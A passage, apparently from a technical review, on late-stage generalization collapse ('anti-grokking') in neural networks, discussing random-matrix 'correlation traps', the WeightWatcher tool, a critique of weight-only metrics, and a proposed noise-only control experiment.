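Generalization can disappear again if training continues long enough. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, studied this late phase, which they call "anti-grokking", with a random-matrix test. They randomly shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve to the shuffled matrix's spectrum, and look for eigenvalues far above the curve's upper edge, which they call "correlation traps". The collapsed network had several, with eigenvalues from over 100 to about 3 million.

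Correlation traps are outliers that remain after the weights are shuffled. They come from a few very large weights or a shared nonzero mean, so they cannot show how the network's weights are arranged to store what it learned. They may still be a useful warning if memorization makes some weights grow much larger than the rest.

Prakash and Martin propose the test in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) as a way to detect overfitting without access to training or test data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) looks for the same collapse with WeightWatcher, the software that automates the test. Neither paper replicates Xu's results, because a correlation trap is a property of a single weight matrix, while the PC1 share and the gap describe a path.

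*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) criticizes measures computed from weights alone because networks with different weights can compute the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling also creates a group of very large weights, which could produce correlation traps in a network that has not overfitted.

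A noise-only run with the same length, optimizer and weight decay would show whether correlation traps can appear without memorization. Independent Adam noise of constant size should not produce these traps, because it gives each weight a roughly Gaussian displacement. But if some weights rarely receive gradients, Adam takes unusually large steps when they do, so noise could also create a few very large entries.
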